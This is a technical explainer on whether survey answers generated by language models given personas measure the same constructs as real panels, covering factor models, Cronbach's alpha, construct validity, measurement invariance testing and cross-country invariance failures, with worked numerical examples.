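# Simulated survey respondents and real panels: what construct validity and measurement invariance predict for answers generated by language models

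## What is a simulated respondent, and what does a questionnaire score claim to measure?

A simulated respondent is a large language model that a researcher has instructed to answer a questionnaire as a particular person would. The model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. The text describing the person is called the profile, or "persona" in many papers. A set of simulated respondents is a simulated sample, or "silicon sample". Researchers usually judge it against a panel, a group of real people who have signed up to answer surveys.

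Psychological questionnaires mostly assess attributes indirectly. To find out how engaged employees are in their work, a researcher asks them to rate ten or twenty statements and adds up the ratings. Each statement is an item, and the attribute behind the items, work engagement, is the construct. Researchers in psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, have studied for about a century when such a total counts as a measure of the construct. The question arises again with simulated respondents, because a language model can give ordinary ratings to statements about its work even though it has no job.

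### From a profile to an answer

In an invented example, a researcher prompts a language model to answer as a 41-year-old woman with a university degree who leads a team of eight at a logistics firm, where she has worked for nine years. The prompt includes the item "I look forward to starting work in the morning" and asks for a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The model returns a 4. Repeating this with 500 profiles and a full questionnaire produces a data file that looks like an export from any survey platform, with a row for each respondent and a column for each item.

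Differences between simulated respondents have to come mainly from differences between their profiles, because without a profile every request to the model is the same. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on moral values 1,000 times with a single prompt. Even at the settings that allow the most variety, the variance of the answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than among people from 19 populations. They compare the procedure to asking one participant the same question repeatedly. Some researchers supply only age and gender in the profile; others add education, income and political leaning, or write the facts up as a short life story. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, described the same real Lithuanian employees at five levels of detail,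 and also in a narrative version.

The researcher also has to decide how to present the items. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, distinguishes between putting all items in one prompt, giving each scale (the set of items for one construct) its own prompt, and sending every item separately. The choice affects why two answers might agree. When the model answers twenty items in one prompt, its earlier answers are part of the text from which it predicts the later ones, so a run of 4s can make further 4s more likely. When each item is sent separately, the answer depends only on the profile and that item, so any correlation between items across the sample must come from the profiles.

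Then there is the matter of turning the model's output into a number. Before it produces a token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every candidate. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, take the logits ℓ₁ to ℓ₅ of the digits 1 to 5 and convert them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(ℓₖ / T) / [exp(ℓ₁ / T) + … + exp(ℓ₅ / T)]

T is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out when it is high and concentrates them when it is low. Suppose the logits for our team leader are −1, 1, 2, 3 and 0. At T = 1, the five answers get probabilities of .01, .09, .23, .64 and .03. At T = 0.5, the probability of a 4 rises to .86. A researcher can record the most probable answer, which is always 4, or the average, which is 3.6 at T = 1. The researcher can also draw an answer at random according to the probabilities, which gives a 3 nearly a quarter of the time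 at T = 1.

Other procedures do not read answers from the logits. The researcher can force the model to choose from a fixed list, have it write out a percentage for every option, or let it answer freely and use a second prompt to classify the reply. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight procedures on four political surveys from the United States and Germany, using 32 million answers generated by ten openly available models. On questions about vote choice, forced choice beat the popular method of reading the first token's probabilities by .15 to .24 on a 0-to-1 index of agreement with individual people's answers. The two hardly differed on a set of questions about social change. Written-out percentages came closest to the spread of opinion within subgroups. Forced choice was also more consistent than first-token probabilities when the researchers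 reversed or relabelled the answer options. The largest models' answers agreed with one another at .74 on a chance-corrected scale under forced choice, compared with .27 for first-token probabilities.

Cummins combined nine models with different temperature or reasoning settings, amounts of demographic detail and ways of presenting the items, producing 252 versions of one simulated sample of 85 people. Versions that ranked the respondents well often did badly at reproducing the spread of answers or the correlation between the two scales. A finding about "simulated respondents" therefore applies to a specific model, type of profile and method of extracting answers, and it may not hold if any of them changes.

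### Where the idea came from and what people want from it

The term "silicon sampling" comes from Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, first-person backstories built from the details of real survey participants and compared the model's answers with those of the matching groups. *Out of One, Many* proposed that a language model's biases differ from group to group in ways that track real opinion, so a suitable backstory could make the model produce the distribution of answers typical of a group. Before then, people had mostly treated bias in language models as a uniform defect. The paper calls success at this kind of simulation "algorithmic fidelity". Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, put forward a similar idea, the "Turing Experiment", in which a model has to reproduce a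 representative sample of study participants rather than pass for one person, as in Alan Turing's test. The early results are sensitive to method. When Cummins reran one of the studies in *Out of One, Many* with 66 alternative set-ups, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from .23 to .84.

Simulated respondents are attractive mostly because they save money and time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė list six intended uses: piloting a study, trying out item wordings, working out how many participants a study needs, adding to samples of hard-to-reach people, checking a new questionnaire for demographic bias, and replacing human samples outright. A pilot may need only the direction of an effect to be right, while a sample size calculation also needs the effect's magnitude and the variance, and replacing human samples requires every property of the data to be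 right at once. Milano and Marocco consider the most ambitious hope to be scale development, in which a new questionnaire would go to a simulated pool before any person saw it. Cummins names Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics among the companies already marketing synthetic participants or panels as a supplement to human respondents or a substitute for them.

### The factor model and reliability

For most of these uses the relations between answers matter at least as much as their averages. The standard way to describe the relations is the one-factor model, which treats every answer as a sum:

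answer = intercept + loading × latent variable + residual

The latent variable is an unobserved quantity that stands for the construct. Each respondent has one value of it, which is the same for all items. The intercept, loading and residual variance belong to the item. The intercept is the expected answer of someone whose latent variable is zero, and the loading is how much the expected answer changes when the latent variable rises by one unit. The residual is the difference between a respondent's actual and expected answers to the item, and its variance is the residual variance. Suppose the item about looking forward to work has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.6, and the team leader's engagement is one unit above the average of zero. Her expected answer is 3.6. If she answers 4 today, perhaps because the weather is good, the residual is 0.4.

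In this model, two items correlate only because both depend on the latent variable. If we rescale the items and the latent variable to have a variance of 1, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings. Two items with loadings of .55 correlate at .30, and two with loadings of .84 correlate at about .70.

Adding up the items lets the residuals partly cancel while the common part accumulates. Reliability is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the common part. The usual estimate of it is Cronbach's alpha, which for rescaled items depends only on their number k and the mean correlation r between pairs of them:

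alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If ten items, each with a variance of 1, have a mean correlation of .30, the variance of their total is 37, made up of 10 from the items themselves and .30 for each of the 90 ordered pairs. If the items all have the same loading, the latent variable accounts for 10 × 10 × .30 = 30 of that variance, and alpha is this share, 30/37, or .81. With a mean correlation of .70, alpha is 70/73, or .96. Adding items also raises alpha. Twenty items with a mean correlation of .30 reach .90, although they are no more strongly correlated than the ten were.

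Even an alpha as high as .96 shows only that the items move together, not that they measure engagement. Anything that pushes all ten answers the same way will raise alpha, whether it is engagement, a habit of agreeing with statements, or a general wish to look good. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the example of a reasoning test whose scores depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about. They warn that "high internal consistency may lower validity", and accept correlations between items as evidence of construct validity only where the theory of the trait predicts them.

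In a simulated sample, alpha can also be high because of how the researcher reads off the answers. Suppose ten items go out in separate prompts, and the profiles move the expected answers to all ten up and down together, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across the sample. Suppose also that drawing answers at random from the token probabilities adds scatter with a standard deviation of 0.8. Two items then correlate at .25 / (.25 + .64) = .28, and alpha is .80, which would be respectable for human data. If the researcher keeps the same model and profiles but records the expected answers instead, the scatter disappears, and every correlation becomes 1, as does alpha. Milano and Marocco draw answers at random because the draws supply the variance specific to each item, without which the data cannot have the structure of human data.

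Alphas from human samples give a rough idea of what is normal. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's benchmark sample of 263 employees, an 18-item scale of attitudes toward change had an alpha of .92 and an 18-item scale of work performance had one of .72. By the formula above, the mean correlations between items were roughly .39 and .13. The performance scale probably has a lower alpha in part because it mixes items on doing the job well with items on counterproductive behaviour, which indicate poor performance. A simulated sample with an alpha of .95 on such a scale would be more consistent than the people it is meant to represent, which would be evidence against the simulation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that over-coherent simulated answers can make a questionnaire look better than the human data warrant.

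### What makes a score a measure of something

If consistency cannot show what a score measures, other evidence is needed. The dominant approach in psychology is still Cronbach and Meehl's construct validation. They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For most constructs, no single outcome can serve as the standard for judging whether scores are correct. But a theory predicts how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable things, and they call this system of predicted relations the nomological network. Construct validation checks whether the test scores show the relations that the theory predicts for the construct.

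Their worked example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, but that would also fit a test of academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety states score higher than people without a diagnosis. Correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which makes the ambition reading hard to defend and is as important as the positive results. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, since the fault may lie in the test or in the theory.

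Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure. Every test combines a trait with a method, and the method itself affects the scores. They therefore propose measuring several traits by several methods and correlating all the scores. Convergent evidence is a substantial correlation between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence requires that this correlation exceed those between different traits, ideally even when the different traits share a method. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings were quite reliable, at about .80 for both traits, but they mostly reflected who was doing the rating and how. In Campbell and Fiske's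 terms, a simulated sample in which one model fills in every questionnaire in one format has a single method, so a correlation between simulated engagement and simulated job satisfaction might come from the method alone.

Psychological theories are loose, and Cronbach and Meehl, who proposed the network account, admitted that a network with few links leaves the meaning of a construct "disturbingly loose". For example, engagement rises with job performance and falls with the intention to quit, but so does job satisfaction, and perhaps good mood. Those two relationships are therefore not enough to define engagement. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with such networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. A simulated sample can thus match human scores closely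 without showing what either set of scores measures.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject the network as a definition of validity. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Correlations with other measures can be evidence of validity, but they do not make a test valid. Validation research should therefore study how the attribute leads to the answer. Their account fits the factor model, which treats the latent variable as the source of the answers. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, they argue that using such models consistently requires taking the latent variable to be real. They add that, in a model of differences between people, the causal claim applies to those differences and does not describe what happens inside any one person.

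The two accounts can disagree about the same simulated sample. Suppose that simulated engagement scores rise with simulated performance, fall with the simulated intention to quit and hardly vary with age, all as theory predicts and as in the human data. Under the network account, this evidence supports reading the scores as engagement scores. It settles little under the causal account. The simulated respondents had different profiles, but the questionnaire measured their engagement only if they also differed in engagement and those differences produced the answers. (Whether a model has any attribute for a test to measure is a separate dispute.) Similarly, a weather forecast may match tomorrow's thermometer reading to within a degree and predict heating bills just as well, but it only predicts the measurement, because tomorrow's air has no effect on today's forecast.

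The causal account also distinguishes between kinds of profile that the network account would treat alike. If the team leader's profile includes an interview in which she complains about her job, her real engagement helped shape the text and therefore the simulated answer, so one could defend that answer as an indirect, noisy measurement of her. A profile that gives only her age, sex and degree provides hardly any such causal path, even if the totals are accurate. Milano and Marocco give the model five numerical personality scores computed from real people's answers, so differences in those scores cause differences in the simulated answers by construction. But a number in a model's input is not obviously the same thing as extraversion, so they rest their case on the network, testing whether the simulated scores relate to traits such as grit and procrastination as human scores do.

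How much this matters depends on how the simulated answers are used. If a company only wants to predict how a panel would have answered, agreement with human data is the right test. Someone developing a new scale also needs to know whether an item will pick up differences in engagement among employed people. If something other than engagement produced the simulated answers, a good result for the item in the simulated sample is weak evidence that it will work in people.

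## What should we see if models and people are measured on the same construct?

Suppose Dutch employees score higher on an engagement scale than Lithuanian employees. The Dutch may be more engaged, or the Dutch wording may be easier to agree with. If the scale has measurement invariance across the two languages, the wording doesn't explain the difference. Researchers test for invariance by comparing how the answers in each group depend on the latent variable, which here is engagement. They can run the same tests with a panel as one group and a simulated sample as the other.

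### Meredith's definition and the four levels

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines the property with an equation that he credits to Mellenbergh:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x stands for the answers, w for the respondent's standing on the latent variable and v for the group. F is the distribution function, which gives the probability of each possible answer. Respondents with the same standing on the latent variable must have the same distribution of answers, whatever group they belong to. If we compare a panel with a simulated sample and already know how engaged a respondent is, learning whether it is a person or a model should not change our prediction of the answers. The two samples may still differ in how engaged they are. The equation applies only if simulated respondents have a standing on the latent variable at all.

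The factor model makes the definition testable. In this model, each item has an intercept τ, a loading λ and a residual variance θ, and a respondent whose latent variable is η has an expected answer of τ + λη. Plotted against η, the expected answers form a straight line in each group. The two lines coincide only if τ and λ are the same in both groups, and the scatter around them is equal only if θ is the same. If the residuals are normally distributed, the definition requires only these three equalities, because nothing else about the distribution of answers at a given η can differ.

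Nobody observes η, so researchers have to work with averages, variances and covariances. If the latent variable has average κ and variance φ in a group, the model implies for that group:

average of an item = τ + λκ

variance of an item = λ²φ + θ

covariance of two items = λ₁λ₂φ

Invariance testing checks whether the same τ, λ and θ fit both groups' data when κ and φ can differ. Psychometricians add these equality constraints in steps, which gives four levels of invariance.

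Configural invariance means that both groups have the same number of factors, with the same items on each. It lets a researcher compare structure, for example to report that items on energy and items on concentration form separate clusters in both samples. Without it, the groups have no common latent variable on which to compare anything else.

Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so that a one-unit difference in engagement changes the answers by the same amount in both groups. In *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) illustrate unequal loadings with a hypothetical mathematics item that has an intercept of 0 in both the United States and Japan, but a loading of 1.0 in the United States and 0.5 in Japan. An item score of 2 then corresponds to a latent score of 2 for an American student and 4 for a Japanese one. With equal loadings, the unit is the same,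 so researchers can compare the variance of engagement and its relations to other variables across groups.

At the scalar level the intercepts are equal too, so the difference between the groups' averages on an item is λ times the difference in κ. That difference comes entirely from the latent variable, so the groups' latent averages can be compared. In Meredith's data on 12 cognitive tests, men and women differed on a test of general information in a way that the factors did not account for. He attributes this to the men's better education. An intercept difference like this would mislead anyone who used that test to compare the sexes on the underlying ability.

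The level of invariance a study needs depends on its purpose. *Measurement invariance of the PROMIS emotional distress and subjective well-being domains* compares autistic teenagers with teenagers in general. The depression scale reached scalar invariance, so researchers can compare the two groups' averages. The anger scale reached only metric invariance, which may be enough for a study that uses anger as an outcome among autistic teenagers alone.

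Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) apply all four levels to real and simulated samples in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, and reserve comparisons of raw averages and analyses of raw scale scores for this level. Comparing averages alone does not require equal residual variances, because the residual variance, θ, does not appear in the equation for the average. It does affect the spread of raw scores and their correlations with other variables. If an item has a loading of 0.8 and the latent variance is 1, engagement contributes .64 to the item's variance. Engagement then accounts for half of the item's variance if θ is .64, and four fifths if θ is .16. If engagement correlates .50 with some outcome, the item will correlate .35 with that outcome at the higher θ and .45 at the lower. Meredith was concerned about selection,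 because equally qualified applicants from two groups have different chances of being chosen when the residual variance is larger in one group.

In a simulated sample, the residual variance depends partly on the researcher's settings. Drawing answers at a higher temperature increases it. Cipriani and colleagues averaged each item over three differently worded prompts, which would cut any scatter that is independent between prompts to a third of its variance. Strict invariance can therefore hold or fail because of the procedure, without any change in how the model treats the items. (Many papers, including that of Wu and colleagues, call the metric level "weak" and the scalar level "strong". Whether comparisons between human groups need the strict level is disputed.)

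### Testing the levels

The usual test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies which items belong to which factor and fits this model to both samples at once. The software finds the loadings, intercepts and variances that bring the model's implied means, variances and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones, and summarises the remaining discrepancy in a chi-square statistic. A latent variable has no natural unit or zero point, so the researcher also has to choose them, for example by setting the factor mean κ to 0 and the factor variance φ to 1 in the panel.

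With ten items and one factor, each sample supplies 10 averages, 10 variances and 45 covariances, so there are 130 numbers to reproduce. The steps are then as follows:

1. The configural model gives each sample its own 10 loadings, 10 intercepts and 10 residual variances. That makes 60 free parameters and leaves 70 degrees of freedom.
2. The metric model has one set of loadings for both samples, and the simulated sample's φ becomes free. This saves nine parameters and raises the degrees of freedom to 79.
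3. The scalar model has one set of intercepts, and the simulated sample's κ becomes free, which gives 88 degrees of freedom.
4. The strict model has one set of residual variances, which gives 98.

Chi-square can only stay the same or rise from one model to the next, since each has less freedom to follow the data. A significance test on the increase sounds like the obvious criterion, but chi-square grows with the number of respondents, so in a large sample even a trivial difference between the groups is significant. Most researchers therefore look at two indices that correct for this in different ways. RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, expresses the misfit beyond chance per degree of freedom and per respondent. For two groups with N respondents in total:

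RMSEA = √[2 × (χ² − df) / (df × N)]

CFI, the comparative fit index, sets the same excess, χ² − df, against the excess of a baseline model in which no items correlate:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

A perfect fit gives an RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1. Common standards for a single model are an RMSEA of at most .06 or .08 and a CFI of at least .90 or .95.

*Development and validation of the perceived university employment support scale* reports a scale that passed every step of invariance testing between male and female students. For the 560 students, the configural model had a chi-square of 576.5 with 328 degrees of freedom. Chi-square exceeded the degrees of freedom by 248.5, which gives an RMSEA of .052. This excess was 2.7 per cent of the baseline model's, which gives a CFI of .973. Constraining the loadings to be equal added 16 degrees of freedom but only 7.4 points of chi-square, less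 than the average increase expected from chance alone. CFI rose to .974 and RMSEA fell to .050, and in the strict model they reached .976 and .046.

The most popular limits on how much fit may worsen come from Chen (2007), *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*. Chen generated artificial data with known violations and recorded how the fit indices changed. Under these limits, a level of invariance holds if CFI falls by at most .010 and RMSEA rises by at most .015 from the previous level. *Psychometric validation and measurement invariance of the Health-Promoting Lifestyle Profile II* applies them to Honduran students. Requiring equal loadings for men and women raised chi-square by 930 for 46 degrees of freedom, but CFI fell only from .968 to .967.

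The result of an invariance test can depend on the criterion. When Wu and colleagues compared mathematics scores between 21 pairs of countries, a chi-square test rejected equal loadings in 19 pairs, whereas the limit of .01 on the change in CFI rejected them in two. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008) suggest a stricter limit of .002. A simulated sample with a fall in CFI of .006 would pass Chen's limit of .01 but fail this one.

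Chen also found that the indices change less when the two groups differ in size. This matters more for simulated samples, because a researcher can generate as many respondents as the budget allows. A violation is harder to detect when comparing 250 people with 5,000 simulated respondents than with 250 simulated respondents.

Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, criticises researchers for not testing the configural model properly before adding constraints. Later steps measure only how much worse the fit gets, so a model that was wrong from the beginning can pass them. The configural model's chi-square is also the sum of the chi-squares for the two samples, so a good fit in the panel can partly hide a poor fit in the simulated sample. It is safer to fit the model to each sample separately first.

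### Equal averages, different engagement

Most informal checks of simulated respondents compare average answers, so it is worth working through what a match shows. Take the item about looking forward to work again. Suppose that it has an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8 in the panel, whose average engagement is 0. In the simulated sample the loading is also 0.8, but the intercept is 3.4 and the average engagement is −0.5. The average answers are:

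panel: 3.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.0

simulated sample: 3.4 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 3.0

The averages are equal even though the simulated sample is half a unit less engaged, because its members answer 0.4 points higher than equally engaged people would. The same answer also corresponds to different levels of engagement in the two samples. Ignoring the residual, a 4 corresponds to an engagement of (4 − 3.0) / 0.8 = 1.25 for a person and (4 − 3.4) / 0.8 = 0.75 for a simulated respondent.

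The researcher couldn't discover this from one item, because many combinations of intercept and latent average give 3.0, but the other items can help. If the remaining nine have an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8 in both samples, their averages in the simulated sample are 2.6, and the item about looking forward to work stands out. The researcher can let that item's intercept differ between the samples and estimate the latent averages from the rest, an approach known as partial invariance. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* does this for parents' and teenagers' reports, following advice that two items with equal intercepts per factor are enough. The approach works only if the items chosen as having equal intercepts really do have them.

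If all ten intercepts are 3.4 in the simulated sample, every simulated average is 3.0, and the scalar model fits perfectly with a latent average of 0, which is wrong by half a unit. The test cannot detect a shift that affects all items in proportion to their loadings. Reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates low engagement, can expose the shift if it comes from a general readiness to agree. An item such as "I dread Monday mornings", with a loading of −0.8, would average 3.4 + (−0.8) × (−0.5) = 3.8 in the simulated sample and 3.0 in the panel. The ordinary items would then imply a latent average of 0 and the reverse-keyed ones −1, so the scalar model would no longer fit.

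Matching averages are weak evidence for another reason. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss studies that give personality questionnaires to language models and find average scores similar to people's. They point out that human averages on a five-point scale tend to be near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample, so almost any unremarkable way of answering will produce similar averages. Even a model that answers 4 to everything averages 3 if half the items are reverse-keyed, because scoring turns those 4s into 2s. Sühr and colleagues conclude that similar averages are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a shared trait. They are not necessary because, with equal intercepts in the example, the simulated average would have been 2.6 even though the item worked in exactly the same way in both samples.

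An average of 2.6 would still be a failure, however, for a simulated sample whose profiles copy the members of the panel. Wu and colleagues divide the factor model into four measurement elements (the factor pattern, loadings, intercepts and residual variances) and three structural ones (the averages, variances and covariances of the factors). Invariance concerns only the measurement elements, because a structural difference between two countries may be what a researcher hopes to find. Simulated respondents who stand in for particular people should match them on all seven elements.

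### Four explanations and what each predicts

A simulated sample may yield a clean factor structure because the profiles convey how engaged each person is and the answers depend on engagement, as people's answers do. But the model might also be following the meaning of the items. Questionnaire items for the same construct tend to be worded alike, so whatever raises the answer to "I have plenty of energy at work" will also raise the answer to "I feel lively at work". It could also be reproducing a stereotype of the profile, giving the answers expected of a typical 41-year-old team leader. Or all of a simulated respondent's answers may depend on how positive or negative that respondent is overall. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

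| Property | Same construct | Meaning of the items | Stereotype of the profile | One good-to-bad dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings | Equal to the human loadings | Highest for items worded most like the rest of the scale | Highest for items on which the stereotyped groups differ most | High for all clearly favourable or unfavourable items, low for neutral ones |
| Intercepts | Equal to the human intercepts | Off by a different amount for each item, depending on how strongly it is worded | Off where the stereotype misjudges how common an experience is | Too high for favourable items, too low for unfavourable ones |
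| Spread | As in people, if the profiles are informative enough | No reason to match people's | Too small among respondents with similar profiles, too large between profile groups | Respondents differ in overall level but hardly in their pattern across constructs |
| Correlations between subscales | As in people | Follow the overlap in wording | High where subscales are tied to the same profile details | Far too high, close to 1 once corrected for unreliability |
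| Relations to outside measures | As in people, including the negligible ones | Strong for similarly worded questionnaires, weak for behaviour and records | Disappear among respondents with the same profile | About equally strong for everything desirable |

Loadings do less to separate these explanations than their place in invariance testing suggests. Suppose a survey has two five-item subscales, one for engagement and one for job satisfaction. In people, all standardised loadings are .7 and the two latent variables correlate .50, so items correlate .49 within a subscale and .25 between subscales. In a simulated sample where everything follows one good-to-bad dimension with the same loadings, all pairs of items correlate .49. Cronbach's alpha is .83 for both subscales in both samples. The two-factor model also fits the simulated data, with a latent correlation of 1. Invariance tests allow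 the correlation between factors to differ between samples because it is a structural element. The simulated sample can therefore pass even the strict level without distinguishing engagement from satisfaction, so a researcher has to look at the correlation itself. There is a hint that real models lean towards a single dimension. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports an average correlation between items of .36 for the median generative model, compared with .22 among 263 employees, and a weaker separation of the subscales.

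To tell whether simulated answers reflect the same construct or a stereotype, we need to know what the profiles contain. Suppose that age, sex, education and role together explain 10 per cent of the variance in real engagement. If a model receives only these details and gives the correct expected answer for each combination, the latent variance is .10 in the simulated sample, compared with 1 among people, and the standard deviation is .32. When each item has its own prompt, random draws add variance to individual items but no covariance between them. If the simulated covariances are nevertheless as large as the panel's, the answers must vary more with the profile than real engagement does. Correlations are not enough for this test, because they can match the panel's even when the latent variance is small, provided the residual variance is small too. The test also fails when all items share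 a prompt, because early answers can add information about the imagined person that the profile lacks.

Cipriani and colleagues encountered a version of this limit. They had predicted a strong correlation between real and simulated scores, but their profiles contained only age, gender and ethnicity. After collecting the data, they judged the hypothesis poorly specified, because the correlation could be high only if those three characteristics largely determined how people answer. A better test would use richer profiles of real employees and an outcome from outside the questionnaire, such as days of absence. If simulated engagement still predicts absence among employees of the same age, sex, education and role, demographic stereotypes cannot fully explain the prediction.

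To isolate the meaning of the items, a researcher needs pairs of items whose similarity in wording does not match how closely the experiences they describe are related in people. "I often stay late because I am absorbed in my work" and "I often stay late because I cannot finish my work" share most of their words, but there is no reason to expect the same people to agree with both. Two symptoms of exhaustion, on the other hand, may occur together in people even though the items describing them share almost no words.

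The bottom row of the table is necessary because even a perfect result in an invariance test shows, at best, that the latent variables are equivalent. As Wu and colleagues point out, this does not establish that the constructs are equivalent. We would also need the latent variables' relations to outside measures to support the claim that both represent engagement.

### What each use requires

Few uses of simulated respondents need all of these properties. Someone choosing between two wordings of an item, for example, only needs the simulated sample to rank them in the same order as a human sample would. Suppose one wording has a loading of .7 in people and the other .4, because it contains a double negative that many misread. Simulated loadings of .9 and .6 would still lead to the right choice. But if the model parses the double negative without difficulty, the simulated data will not reveal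 the problem, however accurate the averages are. The distribution of answers also matters, because an item that nearly everyone agrees with cannot distinguish between respondents.

Researchers who want to find the factors behind a new set of items depend on the pattern of loadings and on the correlations within and between subscales. Intercepts and overall spread do not matter, because factor analysis usually starts from correlations. Simulated respondents could greatly reduce the number of people researchers need to recruit, since Cipriani and colleagues cite guidelines that ask for ten participants per draft item or around 300 in total. A simulated sample that follows the meaning of the items might do reasonably well. One that follows a good-to-bad dimension would merge subscales that people keep apart, and the researcher might discard a real distinction.

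A power analysis, which works out how many participants a study needs, depends on the size of an effect relative to the spread of scores. If a training programme raises engagement by 0.3 points and the standard deviation in people is 1, a study needs about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the simulated sample gets the 0.3 points right but has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the effect looks twice as large relative to that spread, and the calculation gives about 44 per group. With 44 real people per group, the chance of detecting the effect is about 29 per cent. If the planned study concerns a correlation, the simulated sample also has to get the relations between measures right.

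Matching averages is the right criterion only when the goal is to estimate averages, as in an opinion poll. A pollster doesn't need to care whether the loadings are equal or two errors have cancelled out. But pollsters want estimates for questions the panel has not yet answered, and the errors may not cancel there. In the worked example, the error of 0.4 in the intercept happened to offset the lower engagement. On the next item, with a correct intercept, the simulated average would be 2.6 instead of 3.0. A record of matches over many items and topics is therefore more convincing than a close match on one, especially if the human averages were well away from the middle of the scale.

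A simulated sample can replace a human one altogether only if it matches on the four measurement elements, the three structural ones and the relations to outside measures. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė explain that if the averages are right but the correlations between subscales are wrong, any analysis of how one construct influences another through a third will also be wrong. Meredith notes that a test that is invariant between men and women may not remain so once each sex is divided into age groups. Similarly, a simulated sample that matched a national panel overall in every respect could still misrepresent women over 60, so a study of that group would need its own comparison with real people.

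## Do real human groups pass these tests?

Human groups often fail tests of measurement invariance, especially at the scalar level and across countries. A simulated sample that fails against a human panel may therefore differ from it no more than another human group would. To interpret the failure, we need to know how badly human groups fail and which of them make a fair comparison.

### Countries and languages

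*The mismeasure of culture* (Kusano, Napier and Jost, 2025) reports that most scales in personality, political and cross-cultural psychology miss the recommended thresholds when researchers test them. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from personality research. In one comparison of several countries, the CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below .90, so the factor model fitted poorly even before its loadings were tested for equality. The NEO-FFI, a standard personality questionnaire, reached only configural invariance between Asian international and European American groups. Another questionnaire reached partial invariance between languages and between countries. Survey mode also matters. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) includes similar wording and similar methods of data collection among the conditions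 for comparable answers.

A recent case shows the size of a typical failure. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Twelve items asked how competent, honest, benevolent and open scientists are, with three items for each of four factors. Yang and Ma tested all 68 countries together, and then only the 24 where the four-factor model fitted best:

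| Level | CFI, 68 countries | Change | CFI, 24 countries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | .956 | | .973 | |
| Metric | .950 | −.006 | .968 | −.005 |
| Scalar | .921 | −.029 | .948 | −.020 |
| Strict | .870 | −.051 | .924 | −.024 |

In both analyses, holding the loadings equal across groups worsens model fit by no more than Chen's limit of .010, but holding the intercepts equal worsens it by two or three times that limit, even in the countries with the best fit.

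These figures use survey weights, which count some respondents more heavily so that each sample matches its population in age, sex and education. For the same answers, the model fitted acceptably in 37 countries with weights and in 56 without them. In Ghana, the CFI was .761 with weights and .969 without.

Yang and Ma then used alignment to check whether the failure changed any conclusions. Alignment chooses each country's latent average and variance to keep differences in loadings and intercepts small. It gave an acceptable solution for only two of the four factors, benevolence and openness. On the aligned scores, 62 of the 68 countries changed rank, typically by three places and at most by 15, although the old and new rankings still correlated at .971.

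Most of this reshuffling comes from dropping the other two factors. Plain averages of the six remaining items also changed the rank of 62 countries and also correlated at .971 with the original ranking. The scalar model had clearly failed, but correcting for that failure with alignment hardly affected the ranking. When Yang and Ma compared the plain averages with the aligned scores, only 36 countries changed rank, typically by one place, and the correlation was .995. With the aligned scores, they also could not reproduce a link between distrust of scientists and populist attitudes toward science. The coefficient for that link changed when they dropped the two factors but did not change significantly with alignment.

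### Do comparisons need invariance at all?

Results like these have contributed to a dispute about whether researchers should require invariance before comparing groups. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that much non-invariance comes from the arithmetic of rating scales. Suppose two items each have a loading of 0.8, and their averages in one country are 3.0 and 4.0 on a five-point scale. In a second country, the latent average is two units higher. The model then predicts averages of 4.6 and 5.6, but nobody can answer above 5. The second item will appear to work differently there, even if people in both countries understand it the same way.

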